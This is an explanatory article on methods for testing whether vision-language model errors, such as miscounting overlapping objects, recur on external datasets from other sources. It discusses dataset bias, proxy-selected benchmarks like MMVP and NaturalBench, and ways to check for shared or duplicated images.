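# Using external benchmarks to test whether multimodal model failures generalise beyond their original data

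## What an external test of a failure is meant to show

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and either answers in text or scores how well an image and a text match. Researchers test VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images and questions with reference answers. They often generalise from the errors, concluding, for example, that a model cannot count. But a benchmark is a small and rather unusual sample of images, so the errors may come more from the sample than from an inability to count.

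An external test checks whether a model's failure extends beyond the dataset where it was first found (the original benchmark). The researcher builds a second evaluation set (the external set) from other material, selects its items by the feature suspected of causing the errors (the failure property), and sees whether the errors recur.

### Models and benchmarks

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes most current VLMs as having three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a language model reads and produces text, and a connecting mechanism lets the language model use the image vectors. The model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the image, the question and the text so far. The usual task for such models is visual question answering, in which the model answers a question about a photograph with a word or a short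 phrase.

CLIP and the models that follow its design have one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The output is a similarity score, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Such a model cannot answer "How many mugs are there?", so the researcher has to give it captions such as "five mugs" and "six mugs" and see which scores higher.

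A benchmark for either kind of model has a source of images, a method for writing questions, and labels. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, took 204,721 photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection whose images had already been selected in a particular way. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), its compilers searched Flickr, where amateurs upload their photographs, for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tended to return large, centred dogs. They wanted cluttered scenes that showed objects in context, and collected 328,000 such images. For the questions, Agrawal and colleagues told crowd workers to "stump this smart robot" with something any person could answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer scores min(*n*/3, 1), where *n* is the number of those ten workers who gave the same answer, so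 matching at least three of them earns full marks.

Datasets can use the same images but collect their questions differently. *Generating Natural Questions About an Image* (2016) compares three sets of questions about the same 5,000 COCO images. The VQA questions are mostly literal and tied to what is visible, while the newly collected ones draw on a larger vocabulary. The third set comes from COCO-QA, which used an algorithm to turn COCO captions into questions. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that about 70% of COCO-QA's questions ask for an object, only 7% ask for a count, and many are ungrammatical or make no sense. A wrong count on COCO-QA could therefore result from a garbled question rather than a problem with the photograph or the model's visual ability.

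### From errors to a claim about models

An invented example will serve from here on. A researcher shows a VLM 200 kitchen photographs from COCO and asks how many mugs, spoons or plates each contains. The model miscounts in 80 of them. Looking through the 80, she notices that in most of them the objects overlap, like mugs on a rack or spoons in a jar, and she concludes that the model cannot count overlapping objects. Her argument runs:

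1. The model errs on these items.
2. These items share property P (the objects overlap).
3. Therefore the model errs on items with P.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because the items share more than P. They all come from COCO, and one group of people wrote the questions under one set of instructions. Let E(P, *s*) be the model's error rate on items with property P from source *s*. The researcher has measured E(P, COCO) but made a claim about E(P, *s*) for sources in general.

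Several rival explanations fit her 80 errors equally well. COCO's compilers preferred cluttered scenes, so its overlapping mugs may also be small mugs in the background, and the errors may be due to their size. Workers trying to stump a robot may have picked whatever was hardest to count. Some labels may also be wrong, since people who could see the photographs scored about 83% on VQA's number questions, compared with 96% on its yes/no questions. Or the model may have learned to favour small numbers. "2" makes up 26% of the number answers in VQA, and the best model that Agrawal and colleagues trained did especially badly on counts such as 6, 8 and 10. Groups of overlapping objects tend to be large, so a model that favoured small numbers would fail on these same items even if overlap had no effect.

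Successes can be misattributed too. ImageNet is a benchmark for naming the object in a photograph. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) recounts that ImageNet's annotators only had to confirm the label for which each image had been retrieved, which favoured clear pictures of single objects. In the paper's example, a model can score well on "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, by recognising the military uniform that usually appears with it, so a high score does not show that the model can recognise the helmet itself.

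An external test keeps P and changes the source. The researcher finds photographs of overlapping kitchen objects that have no connection to COCO and asks the model to count the objects. If the model miscounts these too, COCO's peculiarities alone are much less likely to explain the failure. This does not prove that overlap is the cause, because overlapping objects are probably small in many collections, and their size could be the cause instead. If the model counts correctly, the cause is more likely to be something specific to COCO, unless the new photographs are simply easier.

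### Why the source is a serious suspect

Evidence that image collections differ in ways their makers never intended predates VLMs. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, invited readers to play "Name That Dataset", a game of matching images to the collections they came from, with three images from each of twelve well-known collections. Most people in their laboratories got more than 75% right. They then trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each collection and tested it on 300 others from each. It identified the right collection 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Different aims explain part of this, since some collections focus on streets and others on countryside. To reduce this effect, they cropped the images of five collections down to the cars, and a classifier still reached 61%, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views of cars, and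 ImageNet had many racing cars.

Their other experiment is the direct precursor of the external test. They trained recognisers for "car" and "person" on one collection and tested them on all six that had labels for both. The scores below are average precision for finding the images that contain the object. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the recogniser ranks images with the object above images without it.

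| Trained on | "Car", same collection | "Car", other five | "Person", same collection | "Person", other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 20.7 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 20.7 | 33.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 99.6 | 25.0 |
| Average of all six | 53.4 | 27.5 | 43.7 | 23.4 |

On average, performance roughly halves when a model is tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Torralba and Efros suspected four causes: which images the compilers selected, how photographers frame their subjects, how annotators apply a label, and which images serve as examples of "not a car". They did not blame the algorithms alone, because no sensible algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side if every car in its training set is a racing car seen from behind.

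In the "person" columns, recognisers trained on PASCAL VOC and ImageNet did better on some other collections than on their own. The ImageNet one scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC, but below 12 on each of the other three, because Caltech-101 and MSRC were easy. A change in score between sources therefore reflects both how well the model copes with new material and how hard that material is. If the kitchen model's error rate dropped on new material, that could likewise be because the material was easier.

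The 2011 recognisers learned from a few thousand examples in a single collection. VLMs train on enormous quantities of web data, so the halving can't be used as an estimate for them. However, later work found it easier to tell which collection an image came from. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) reports that features from a neural network separated twelve collections much better than older features did. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with three huge web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) and reached 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%.

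Researchers dispute what the networks had recognised. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the accuracy to traces of the images' original resolution, which survive resizing to a common format. They fed 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, 100 pixels square, to three trained classifiers. Each classifier assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp, where images of that size are common. When they grouped real images by content, without using the collection names, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. That figure probably understates the differences in content, because such grouping picks up only the broadest divisions; a simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%. Either way, the kitchen researcher has reason to check whether her external photographs are larger and sharper than COCO's, because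 the miscounting may disappear for that reason alone.

### Four claims that one sentence can hide

"VLMs miscount overlapping objects" is a sentence that at least four different findings could support.

The failure may recur on new items from the same source. If the researcher draws more COCO images of kitchens with overlapping objects, has questions written in the same way, and finds the same failure, the pattern she saw in the original 80 errors is unlikely to be due to chance. Using new items also guards against selection bias, which inflates the apparent failure rate when items are picked because the model got them wrong. However, the new images still reflect the habits of COCO's compilers.

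An external set tests whether a failure also occurs on data from another source. It is not obvious how different that source has to be. Most of the collections in the 2011 experiments came from the Internet, and recognisers still transferred badly between them. On the other hand, two collections from Flickr contain photos by the same kind of amateur photographers, who may all photograph a kitchen in the same way.

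A failure may also return when the question format changes. Instead of asking for a number, the researcher can offer a list of options or ask a yes/no question, such as whether there are six mugs. Agrawal and colleagues scored their models on open answers and on a choice among 18 options. With options, their best model's accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on questions that were neither yes/no nor number questions, but only from 37% to 38% on number questions. This small gain doesn't prove that the counting errors had little to do with format, because the option lists always included the most popular answers, among them "1", "2", "3" and "4", and so did little to narrow down a count.

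Finally, the failure may also appear in other models. If five VLMs from different developers all miscount the mugs, the cause is not a quirk of one training run, but it could still be the data. A wrong label causes every model that counts correctly to be scored as wrong. Models with different designs can also respond to the same accidental feature of a dataset. The three classifiers that Saleknia and Sabokrou trained had quite different architectures, yet they confused the collections in nearly the same pattern. Including a CLIP-style model complicates the comparison further, because the researcher must turn the question into captions, which changes the format as well as the model.

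Some of these findings can hold without the others. The miscounting might appear in a second COCO sample and in all five models, but not in photographs from any other source.

### Neighbouring tests

An out-of-distribution test measures how a model copes with inputs unlike those it learned from. Vo lists corruptions such as noise and blur, altered textures, and unfamiliar material such as medical images or charts. The tester chooses inputs because they differ from the training data, and usually reports a general loss of accuracy. An external set, by contrast, can be ordinary. *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis* (2014) explains the underlying distinction between datasets and domains, which is that one dataset may contain several visual domains and one domain may span several datasets. COCO has both kitchens and ski slopes, and its kitchens may look much like those in another collection.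 That collection qualifies for the external test because it has a separate origin and contains some of the same objects, such as mugs.

A replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible. Liu and He cite ImageNetV2, a set of new images collected by following the protocol for ImageNet's validation set. Models still scored lower on the new images. In the kitchen example, a replication would repeat the paired Flickr searches with the same instructions about the robot. This would show whether the result is stable. But if the procedure itself produces the failure, for instance by favouring cluttered backgrounds, a faithful replication will produce it again.

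A contamination check looks for test items, or near copies of them, in the training data. COCO is an obvious candidate for such a check because researchers both train and test on it, and five of the six early question-answering datasets that *Visual Question Answering* lists took images from it. Contamination usually raises scores, because a model can repeat memorised answers, so it is more likely to hide a weakness than to create the appearance of one. New photographs reduce the risk of contamination but make the comparison harder to interpret. If the VLM had memorised some of the COCO kitchen answers, its error rate would be higher on the external set even if the objects in both sets of photographs were equally hard to count.

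## Defining the property by which items are chosen

To run an external test, a researcher has to be able to recognise the failure property, P, in photographs unrelated to COCO. She can define P in three ways. The first is by content that a person can check, such as "overlapping objects", although two people sorting the same kitchen photographs may disagree about a fork lying across a plate. The second is by the error of a proxy, a model that stands in for the one under test. For example, CLIP might give almost the same vector to a photograph of five mugs and one of six, and she could collect the pairs that it confuses in this way. The third is by the tested model's own error, which she could find by running the VLM on a large batch of new photographs and keeping the ones in which it miscounts.

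### Content that a person can check

A content definition describes the image and the question, so someone who has never run a model can apply it. For the kitchen photographs, it might read, "at least two of the objects to be counted overlap, so that one hides part of another." If the question asks how many forks there are, a fork that overlaps only a plate does not meet this definition. A question has two possible referents if its wording fits two things in the image, as when it asks for the colour of "the mug" and the photograph shows a red mug and a blue one. An object has an unusual colour if most people would expect a different one, as with a blue banana.

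A rule like this works for any source and any model, including future models. The researcher can also use it to find matched controls, which are items from the same source that resemble the test items but lack the property. Here, a matched control would be a photograph with the same number of mugs, standing apart. Two people can apply the rule separately, so she can measure how often they agree before testing.

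*CDH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for errors that arise when a model relies on common sense over the image, shows why the controls matter. It reports separate scores for CF and CS items, which apparently stand for counterfactual (the image contradicts common sense) and commonsense (it does not). On two-way questions, GPT-5.4 scored 93.33% on CS items and 63.67% on CF items, a drop of about 30 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.67% on CS items and 90.33% on CF items, which were supposed to be harder. On multiple-choice questions, though, Gemini's score fell from 89.00% on CS items to 81.67% on CF items. With only the CF scores, a researcher could not have told whether a model does badly on surprising images or on the questions in general.

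The main weakness of a content definition is that someone has to think of it first. It can also be vaguer than it looks. Red bananas, for example, are unusual in some countries and ordinary in others. If the property is rare, a person may have to look through thousands of photographs to find a hundred that qualify. And a rule that everyone applies in the same way can still miss the real cause of the failure, which for the mugs might be their size.

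### The tested model's own errors

If P means "the model answers this item wrongly", then E(P, *s*) is 100% for every source by definition, so a set of such items cannot show that a failure recurs. The set can suggest a pattern, but selection bias will make it look stronger than it is.

However, this is a very efficient way to find errors. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents AuditDM, which trains one VLM to audit another. The auditor writes questions about an image, or instructions for altering the image, and is rewarded during training when the target model's answer differs in meaning from the answer of a group of other models. The researchers started from 20,000 image-question pairs in VQAv2, the successor to VQA. Of the new items the trained auditor produced, 91.1% exposed a confirmed error in PaliGemma2-3B, a small VLM from Google, compared with 21.4% for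 the same system before training. The 91.1% measures how well the search finds errors, not PaliGemma2-3B's overall error rate.

AuditDM assumes that a question is probably answerable if the other models agree on an answer, and that the target model is rarely right when all the others are wrong. Liu and colleagues checked both assumptions, but even if they hold, the search misses failures that VLMs share, because it rewards disagreement and there is none when every model makes the same mistake. These shared failures matter most for a claim about VLMs in general.

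*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) searches more cautiously. It starts with items that a model answers correctly, then alters the image, the wording or both. Some errors seem to need both changes, and for these it compares four versions of the item: the original, one with only the image changed, one with only the text changed, and one with both changed. It counts the error only if the model gets the first three right and an automated judge confirms that the correct answer has stayed the same. The judge confirmed 81.7% of all the apparent failures, and the four-way check rejected 22.5% of those that seemed to need both changes. So about one apparent failure in five was rejected, even in a system built to avoid false alarms. A researcher who collects a model's errors without such a check will probably also collect many wrong labels and altered questions. The same caution applies to related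 searches such as DASH, which looks for images that lead VLMs to report absent objects.

### Fixing the prediction before the test

Suppose the researcher writes down, before collecting any photographs, a prediction that the VLM will miscount mugs more often when they overlap than in similar photographs where they do not. The results could contradict this prediction, but no result could do so if she defined the property P by the tested model's errors.

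If she chooses items by a proxy, such as whether CLIP confuses a pair of images, she can predict that VLMs will do badly on those pairs, and this could turn out to be false. But until she looks at the pairs, she does not know whether they differ in overlap, lighting or the direction a handle points, so she has predicted nothing about any of these. If she looks and then calls the property "overlap", she has chosen the description after seeing the items, and it may fit them by accident, as it may have fitted her original 80 errors. She can fix a prediction about what is in the image in advance only if she defines the property by content.

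Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, argue that evaluators cannot anticipate every failure, so an evaluation should not assume in advance which behaviours to look for. They have some evidence for this. GPT-4 named 14 patterns of failure when they showed it errors from their search, but only two of those 14 when they asked for patterns without showing it any errors.

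A researcher can form a hypothesis by searching for a model's errors, but this does not mean that the items that suggested the hypothesis can also test it. She can write a description of what she found, then collect new items using only that description. If the description is wrong, the results on the new items may reveal it.

### From confused captions to named patterns

Tong and colleagues' system, MultiMon, follows this order. It looks for failures in text-to-image systems, which generate a picture from a written prompt. In 2023 many of these systems used CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into a vector. If two prompts with different meanings get nearly the same vector, the system has almost no information to distinguish them, and at least one of the pictures is likely to be wrong. Tong and colleagues call this "erroneous agreement", and it lets them look for failures without generating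 any pictures.

MultiMon first compares every pair of sentences in a corpus to find pairs that CLIP encodes alike even though their meanings differ. Two captions may have similar CLIP vectors because they say the same thing, so MultiMon also compares them using DistilRoBERTa, a language model trained on text alone. It discards any pair whose DistilRoBERTa vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and from the rest takes the 150 pairs that CLIP encodes most alike. The researchers used the captions in COCO and the sentences in SNLI, a collection made for research on inference. COCO's captions alone contained more than two million pairs that CLIP encoded similarly and DistilRoBERTa did not.

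Next, a language model reads the 150 pairs and describes what they have in common. Typical pairs are "a sky with one balloon" and "a sky with two balloons", or "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat". The 14 patterns GPT-4 described include negation, quantifiers such as "few" and "many", spatial relations, and confusion over who does what to whom.

The language model then writes new pairs from each description, 82 per pattern in the main experiment. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. The success rate was 100% for "negation", 89.6% for "spatial relations", 35.3% for "attribute differences" (such as colour and size) and 1.2% for "homonyms". GPT-4 had inferred the "homonyms" description from the original errors, but almost none of the new pairs supported it.

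Finally, Tong and colleagues tested whether the pictures were wrong too. They took 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a version that started with random COCO captions instead of captions that had been confused with each other, and gave each pair to one of four text-to-image systems. Two of the researchers labelled the pictures without knowing which version had produced the pair. At least one of the two pictures was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the others. The 20% is a useful baseline for how often these systems failed on plausible prompts.

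Some of the failures also appeared in systems with other text encoders. DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, and DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary, each failed on about 70% of the 27 prompts tested. But those prompts came from the figures in an earlier version of the paper, where they had served as striking examples of failure, so the rate for ordinary MultiMon prompts could well be lower. Because all of these systems generate images, the results provide little direct evidence about VLMs that answer questions.

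MultiMon's patterns also depend on the material it searches. It found confusion between past, present and future only in the COCO captions, and confusion between numbers only in SNLI. The description of a pattern also leaves much about the items unspecified. GPT-4 wrote pairs from the description of "quantifiers" that succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% for Claude and 0% for GPT-3.5 from the same description. A definition that produces such different items depending on who applies it is too loose for an external test, because a second team should be able to apply it and get much the same set.

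### Image pairs that CLIP cannot tell apart

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) takes the idea of erroneous agreement from MultiMon and applies it to images and to VLMs that answer questions. It uses DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text, to check CLIP's similarity scores. It searches ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection of web images, for image pairs whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The paper calls these "CLIP-blind pairs".

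The researchers then looked for a visible difference in each pair that CLIP seemed to have missed and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model sees one image at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing between two options earns 25%.

In late 2023, OpenAI's VLM GPT-4V scored 38.7%. It and Google's Gemini were the only models to beat chance; LLaVA-1.5, an open-source VLM, scored 24.7%. Four human volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The models were scored on pairs of questions, and if the volunteers' errors fell at random, they would have got about 92% of the pairs, which is still far above the models' scores. Swapping the order of the options or relabelling them changed GPT-4V's score by less than two points, so the answer format is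 unlikely to explain the result. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the scores are not evidence about current ones.

The paper attributes the failures to the image encoder. Its main evidence is a comparison of CLIP's accuracy with that of the VLMs on nine question patterns, which GPT-4 identified by sorting the questions. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP's image encoder. It was 0.72 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-4V. Each correlation is based on only nine points. For LLaVA-1.5, the "proxy" is also a component of the tested model, so the method comes close to selecting items by the model's own error. GPT-4V, for which the correlation was weak, is a fairer test of whether CLIP's weaknesses predict those of another model.

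In a further experiment, the researchers fed LLaVA a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 vectors. Its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to as much as 18.7%, although it became worse at following instructions. DINOv2's vectors were bound to be useful on this benchmark, because DINOv2 had helped to choose the pairs and could separate every one of them. The gain is therefore not direct proof that CLIP's encoder caused the failures. MAE, another encoder trained without text, provides better evidence because it played no part in the selection. It raised the score of LLaVA-1.5 from 24.7% to 27.3%, but this gain amounts to about four pairs.

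### Captions matched to the wrong photograph

*NaturalBench* (2024) looks for photographs that a proxy matches with the wrong caption. Take two photographs *i*₀ and *i*₁ with captions *t*₀ and *t*₁, and let *S*(*i*, *t*) be the similarity score that a model such as CLIP gives to an image and a text. The model matches the pairs correctly if both true combinations score higher than both false ones. It mismatches them if at least one of these holds:

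- *S*(*i*₀, *t*₀) < *S*(*i*₀, *t*₁)
- *S*(*i*₀, *t*₀) < *S*(*i*₁, *t*₀)
- *S*(*i*₁, *t*₁) < *S*(*i*₀, *t*₁)
- *S*(*i*₁, *t*₁) < *S*(*i*₁, *t*₀)

In the first case, for example, the model matches the first photograph with the wrong caption, and in the second it matches the first caption with the wrong photograph.

The first round used Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs from Flickr. The researchers kept pairs of photographs that both CLIP and BLIP-2 (another VLM that can score how well an image and a text match) got wrong, which left about 2,000. Annotators removed about 800 pairs in which one caption described both photographs, because the models had made no real mistake on them. From the two captions in each remaining pair, ChatGPT wrote two questions, one with the answer "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and one the other way round. It also wrote some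 multiple-choice questions in the same way. Two annotators then looked at each photograph and chose between the two answers and "unanswerable". A question stayed only if they agreed on the correct answer. This check matters because ChatGPT saw only the captions, which leave things out. Flickr30K yielded 3,600 items, each an image with a question and an answer.

Each group has four items, made by asking two questions about each of two photographs. Group accuracy counts a group as correct only if the model gets all four items right. Random guessing gets about 6% of groups right. A model that ignores the image and gives a fixed answer to each question, such as always "yes", gets half the items right but no groups, because each question has different answers for the two photographs.

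To test this design, the researchers split six popular benchmarks in half and trained GPT-3.5, without images, on the questions and answers in one half. On the other half it scored far above chance, and sometimes matched LLaVA-1.5 trained on the same material with images. The answers were easy to guess from the questions. In one benchmark, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. After the same training on half of *NaturalBench*, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. It is therefore hard to attribute failures on *NaturalBench* to some questions being harder than others to guess without the image.

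The researchers repeated the procedure on other sources. They obtained 4,000 more English items from DOCCI, whose captions run to more than 100 words, using versions of CLIP built for longer texts. They also obtained 1,200 items each in Chinese and Hindi from XM3600, which has captions in many languages, bringing the total to 10,000. On all the English items, humans reached 92.1% group accuracy and GPT-4o scored 39.6%. In a 2025 revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.3% and OpenAI's o3 scored 55.1%. Both newer models date from 2025, so these scores may understate what VLMs can do now. For the yes/no questions, group accuracy by source was as follows.

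| Model | Flickr30K | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat-V1.2-Plus | 26.5 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 28.2 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| o3 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| Humans | 91.5 | 92.2 |

The weakness clearly appears again on the second source, and for the three strongest models it is nearly the same size. Qwen2-VL and InternVL, almost level on Flickr30K, are more than 20 points apart on DOCCI. The two rounds used different proxies to choose the pairs, so we can't tell whether the photographs or the selection caused the change. The Hindi items also test understanding of Hindi. InternLM-XC2-7B scored 15.9% on them, and 35.6% once ChatGPT had translated the questions into English. Hindi therefore lowered its score by about 20 points, but it still failed on nearly two-thirds of the groups in English.

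Much of the difficulty of *NaturalBench* comes from selecting pairs by proxy error. The researchers also wrote questions for randomly matched Flickr30K pairs. GPT-4o's group accuracy was 72.5% on these and 38.3% on the pairs that CLIP-like models confuse. For one version of LLaVA-NeXT, an open-source VLM, the figures were 86.0% and 15.9%, so it scored higher than GPT-4o on the random pairs but lower on the others. Group accuracy on *NaturalBench* therefore describes performance on photographs that CLIP-like models confuse, and should not be read as a general failure rate for questions about photographs.

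### When one proxy error covers several properties

The nine patterns in MMVP describe very different features of an image, including the direction something faces, the number of objects, colour, written text, and camera viewpoint. This leaves open whether "CLIP encodes these two images almost alike" should count as one failure property or nine.

There is a case for using a single property. The definition is exact, anyone with the two encoders can apply it to any collection of images, and it suggests a single mechanism, which is that CLIP keeps the general content of an image but loses the detail. If that causes the failures, then mistakes about which way an object faces and mistakes about how many spoons are in a picture may belong in the same category.

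However, model performance differs between patterns. *Eyes Wide Shut?* also reports a test of ten CLIP-style models on 15 pairs of images per pattern. Larger models and more training data helped with colour and with the state of an object, such as whether a flag is blowing in the wind, but not reliably with the other seven patterns. The best overall model, DFN ViT-H-14, correctly matched 73.3% of the "state" pairs and 13.3% of the "text" pairs. Fifteen pairs per pattern are too few for precise figures, but the difference is large.

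This matters when the source changes, because the error rate for the whole set is an average of the error rates for the patterns, weighted by how common each pattern is. At DFN's rates, a set that is 80% "state" and 20% "text" would have an error rate of 39%, while a set with the reverse mixture would have an error rate of 75%. The error rate would nearly double even though the model was no worse at either task. Street photographs contain more writing than kitchen photographs do, so a change of source could plausibly shift the mixture towards "text".

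Labelling the items afterwards is of limited help in explaining why a model fails. *NaturalBench* gives each item between one and eight tags from a list of 27 skills, because a single question can involve several. Asking whether two dogs differ significantly in size, for example, involves counting, size and comparison. When a model gets this question wrong, the tags do not show which skill caused the error. GPT-4o's scores for the individual tags all lie between 35.1% and 44.2%. The range may be this narrow because the overlapping tags blur real differences, or because the content of the question matters less than the fact that the two photographs are easily confused.

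Some of the difficulty may come from how the models answer rather than from the images. VLMs often give the same answer for both photographs, whatever they show. Forcing GPT-4o to give each of the two answers to exactly two of the four items in a group raised its group accuracy from 40.5% to 75.6%. The forced version is easier, since random guessing now succeeds one time in six. Even so, the 35-point gain suggests that GPT-4o had often detected the difference between the photographs but answered "yes" to both. No description of the photographs would capture this preference for "yes", because it is a property of the model's answers.

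For an external test, it is therefore safer to use "CLIP confuses these" only to find candidates. If the kitchen researcher searches with CLIP and finds pairs that differ in the number of spoons, the direction of a handle and the label on a jar, she has three hypotheses. Each needs its own content rule, prediction and new photographs. She may find that only the difference in spoon number causes failures on the new photographs, which a single score for all CLIP-blind pairs would have hidden.

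## How separate the external set must be

The kitchen researcher now has a rule for recognising overlapping objects, and she needs photographs from outside COCO. How separate they must be from COCO depends on what else could explain her 80 errors. Two evaluation sets are disjoint at a given level if they share nothing at that level, but they can still overlap completely at another.

### Six levels of disjointness

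Each level in the table removes a different rival explanation.

| Level | The two sets are disjoint if | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Items | no item is in both | The pattern arose by chance, or because she picked items the model got wrong |
| Images | no photograph in one is a copy or near copy of a photograph in the other | A few odd photographs, each with several questions, caused most of the errors |
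| Source | their photographs come from collections with no common parent | The compilers' habits, such as COCO's preference for clutter, caused the errors |
| Questions and labels | different people or programs, with different instructions, wrote the questions and answers | Awkward wording or wrong labels caused the errors |
| Training data | the tested model did not learn from any image or item in the external set | The model's memory of these photographs or answers affected its score |
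| Decisions | the external set influenced none of the choices made in the original study | The researcher adjusted her definition, prompt or scoring to suit the external set |

Sets that share no images also share no items, since every item includes an image. But sets with no items in common can still share images. For example, the original benchmark might ask how many mugs are on a rack, and a new item might ask how many mugs in the same photograph are blue. If steam from a kettle blurs the photograph, the model may miscount both times.

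Sets can also share a source without sharing any images. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) took many of the test photographs in *OODBench* from COCO's 2017 validation set. Most of the models they wanted to study had trained on COCO's training set, which contains none of the validation photographs. A search for shared images would therefore find nothing for these models, which Lin and colleagues call a "false-zero overlap". The same people chose both sets in the same way, so testing on the validation set cannot show whether a failure extends beyond COCO.

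An external set can take its images from a new source but keep the same method of writing questions. *NaturalBench* moved from Flickr30K to DOCCI, but ChatGPT wrote the English questions for both, so any recurring flaw in its questions could have affected both sets of results. By contrast, the three sets of questions used different methods for the same 5,000 COCO images.

Whether the evaluation data is separate from the training data depends on the model as well as the two evaluation sets. The same kitchen photographs can be in one VLM's training data but not in another's, so the researcher has to consider each model separately. Drawing the external set from a different source does not guarantee separation, because a developer may have trained on that set too.

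### When two names hide one source

Benchmarks often borrow photographs from each other. The table gives the usual account of where some widely used datasets got theirs.

| Dataset | What it contains | Where its photographs come from |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Open questions about photographs | COCO |
| A-OKVQA | Questions that need outside knowledge | COCO |
| POPE | Yes/no questions about whether an object is present | COCO in the standard version; A-OKVQA and GQA in others |
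| LVIS | Outlines of objects in a large number of categories | COCO |
| Visual Genome | Labels for objects, their attributes and their relations | Photographs found in both COCO and YFCC100M, a large Flickr collection |
| GQA | Questions that a program generated from Visual Genome's labels | Visual Genome, and therefore COCO |

A researcher who finds a failure on VQAv2 and sees it again on A-OKVQA has tested it on new questions, but both datasets take their images from COCO. A paper may also report POPE results on COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. The photographs in all three trace back to COCO, so similar results are especially easy to misread as agreement between three separate datasets.

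GQA is harder to classify. A program generated its questions, whereas VQA's came from crowd workers trying to stump a robot. However, GQA's photographs passed through COCO's selection process before they reached Visual Genome. A test that moves from COCO to GQA, as one study in the next section does, can therefore help to rule out question wording as the cause of a failure, but not COCO's bias towards cluttered scenes.

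Searching for copies may not reveal this kind of shared origin. COCO's labelled training and validation sets contain only some of the photographs its compilers collected. The researcher could compare a GQA photograph with every labelled COCO image, find no match, and wrongly conclude that it did not come from COCO's collection. It is safer to trace each collection's sources through its documentation and then compare image identifiers for the release she plans to use.

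The four sources that Lin and colleagues name for *OODBench* (COCO, LVIS, nuScenes and Cityscapes) are less varied than they look. LVIS adds new labels to COCO photographs, while nuScenes and Cityscapes consist of street scenes recorded for research on self-driving cars. A researcher who started with COCO and wants to test a claim about kitchens would therefore find relevant images only from COCO.

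How far back a researcher should trace a collection's origins depends on which explanation for the failure she wants to rule out. If she suspects COCO's method of searching for pairs of objects, Flickr30K is separate enough, because different people selected its photographs for different purposes. But both datasets drew their photographs from Flickr, so if she suspects the habits of its amateur photographers, she needs a collection from another source or photographs she takes herself.

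### Finding copies of a photograph

Even datasets built independently can contain the same picture, because people repost photographs and dataset builders search the same web. The simplest check is to compute a hash of each file's bytes, using a function such as SHA-256, and look for matches. This finds exact copies but misses photographs that were saved again at a different quality, because that changes the bytes and therefore the hash.

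A perceptual hash is a code that stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. One kind, dHash, shrinks the image to a tiny greyscale version and records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour. Another, pHash, breaks the image into patterns of light and dark, keeps the coarsest ones, and records which are stronger than the median. Both produce a string of bits, usually 64. The auditor treats two images as possible copies if their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their strings differ, is below a chosen threshold.

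Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMNIVCBENCH*, used both hashes to check a benchmark of questions about figures from cell biology papers. They compared its 4,428 images with 327,601 images in a training corpus they had built from the same supply of figures. They found no exact copies with SHA-256. They then looked for pairs with a Hamming distance of six or less, and found 22,768 when only one hash had to match and 45 when both did. They examined the 45 pairs by eye and confirmed no duplicates.

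It may seem odd that there were so many false alarms. If two 64-bit strings were random, the probability that they differed in six places or fewer would be

Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(64, *k*) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹².

Li and colleagues compared about 1.45 billion pairs of images. If images were random, the expected number of chance matches would be about 0.01 even with two hashes. Real images often share a layout, which makes false matches more likely. Two bar charts may both have a white background, an axis on the left and a few dark columns, and microscope pictures can resemble each other in the same way. Kitchen photographs with a worktop across the middle and cupboards above it could also produce false matches.

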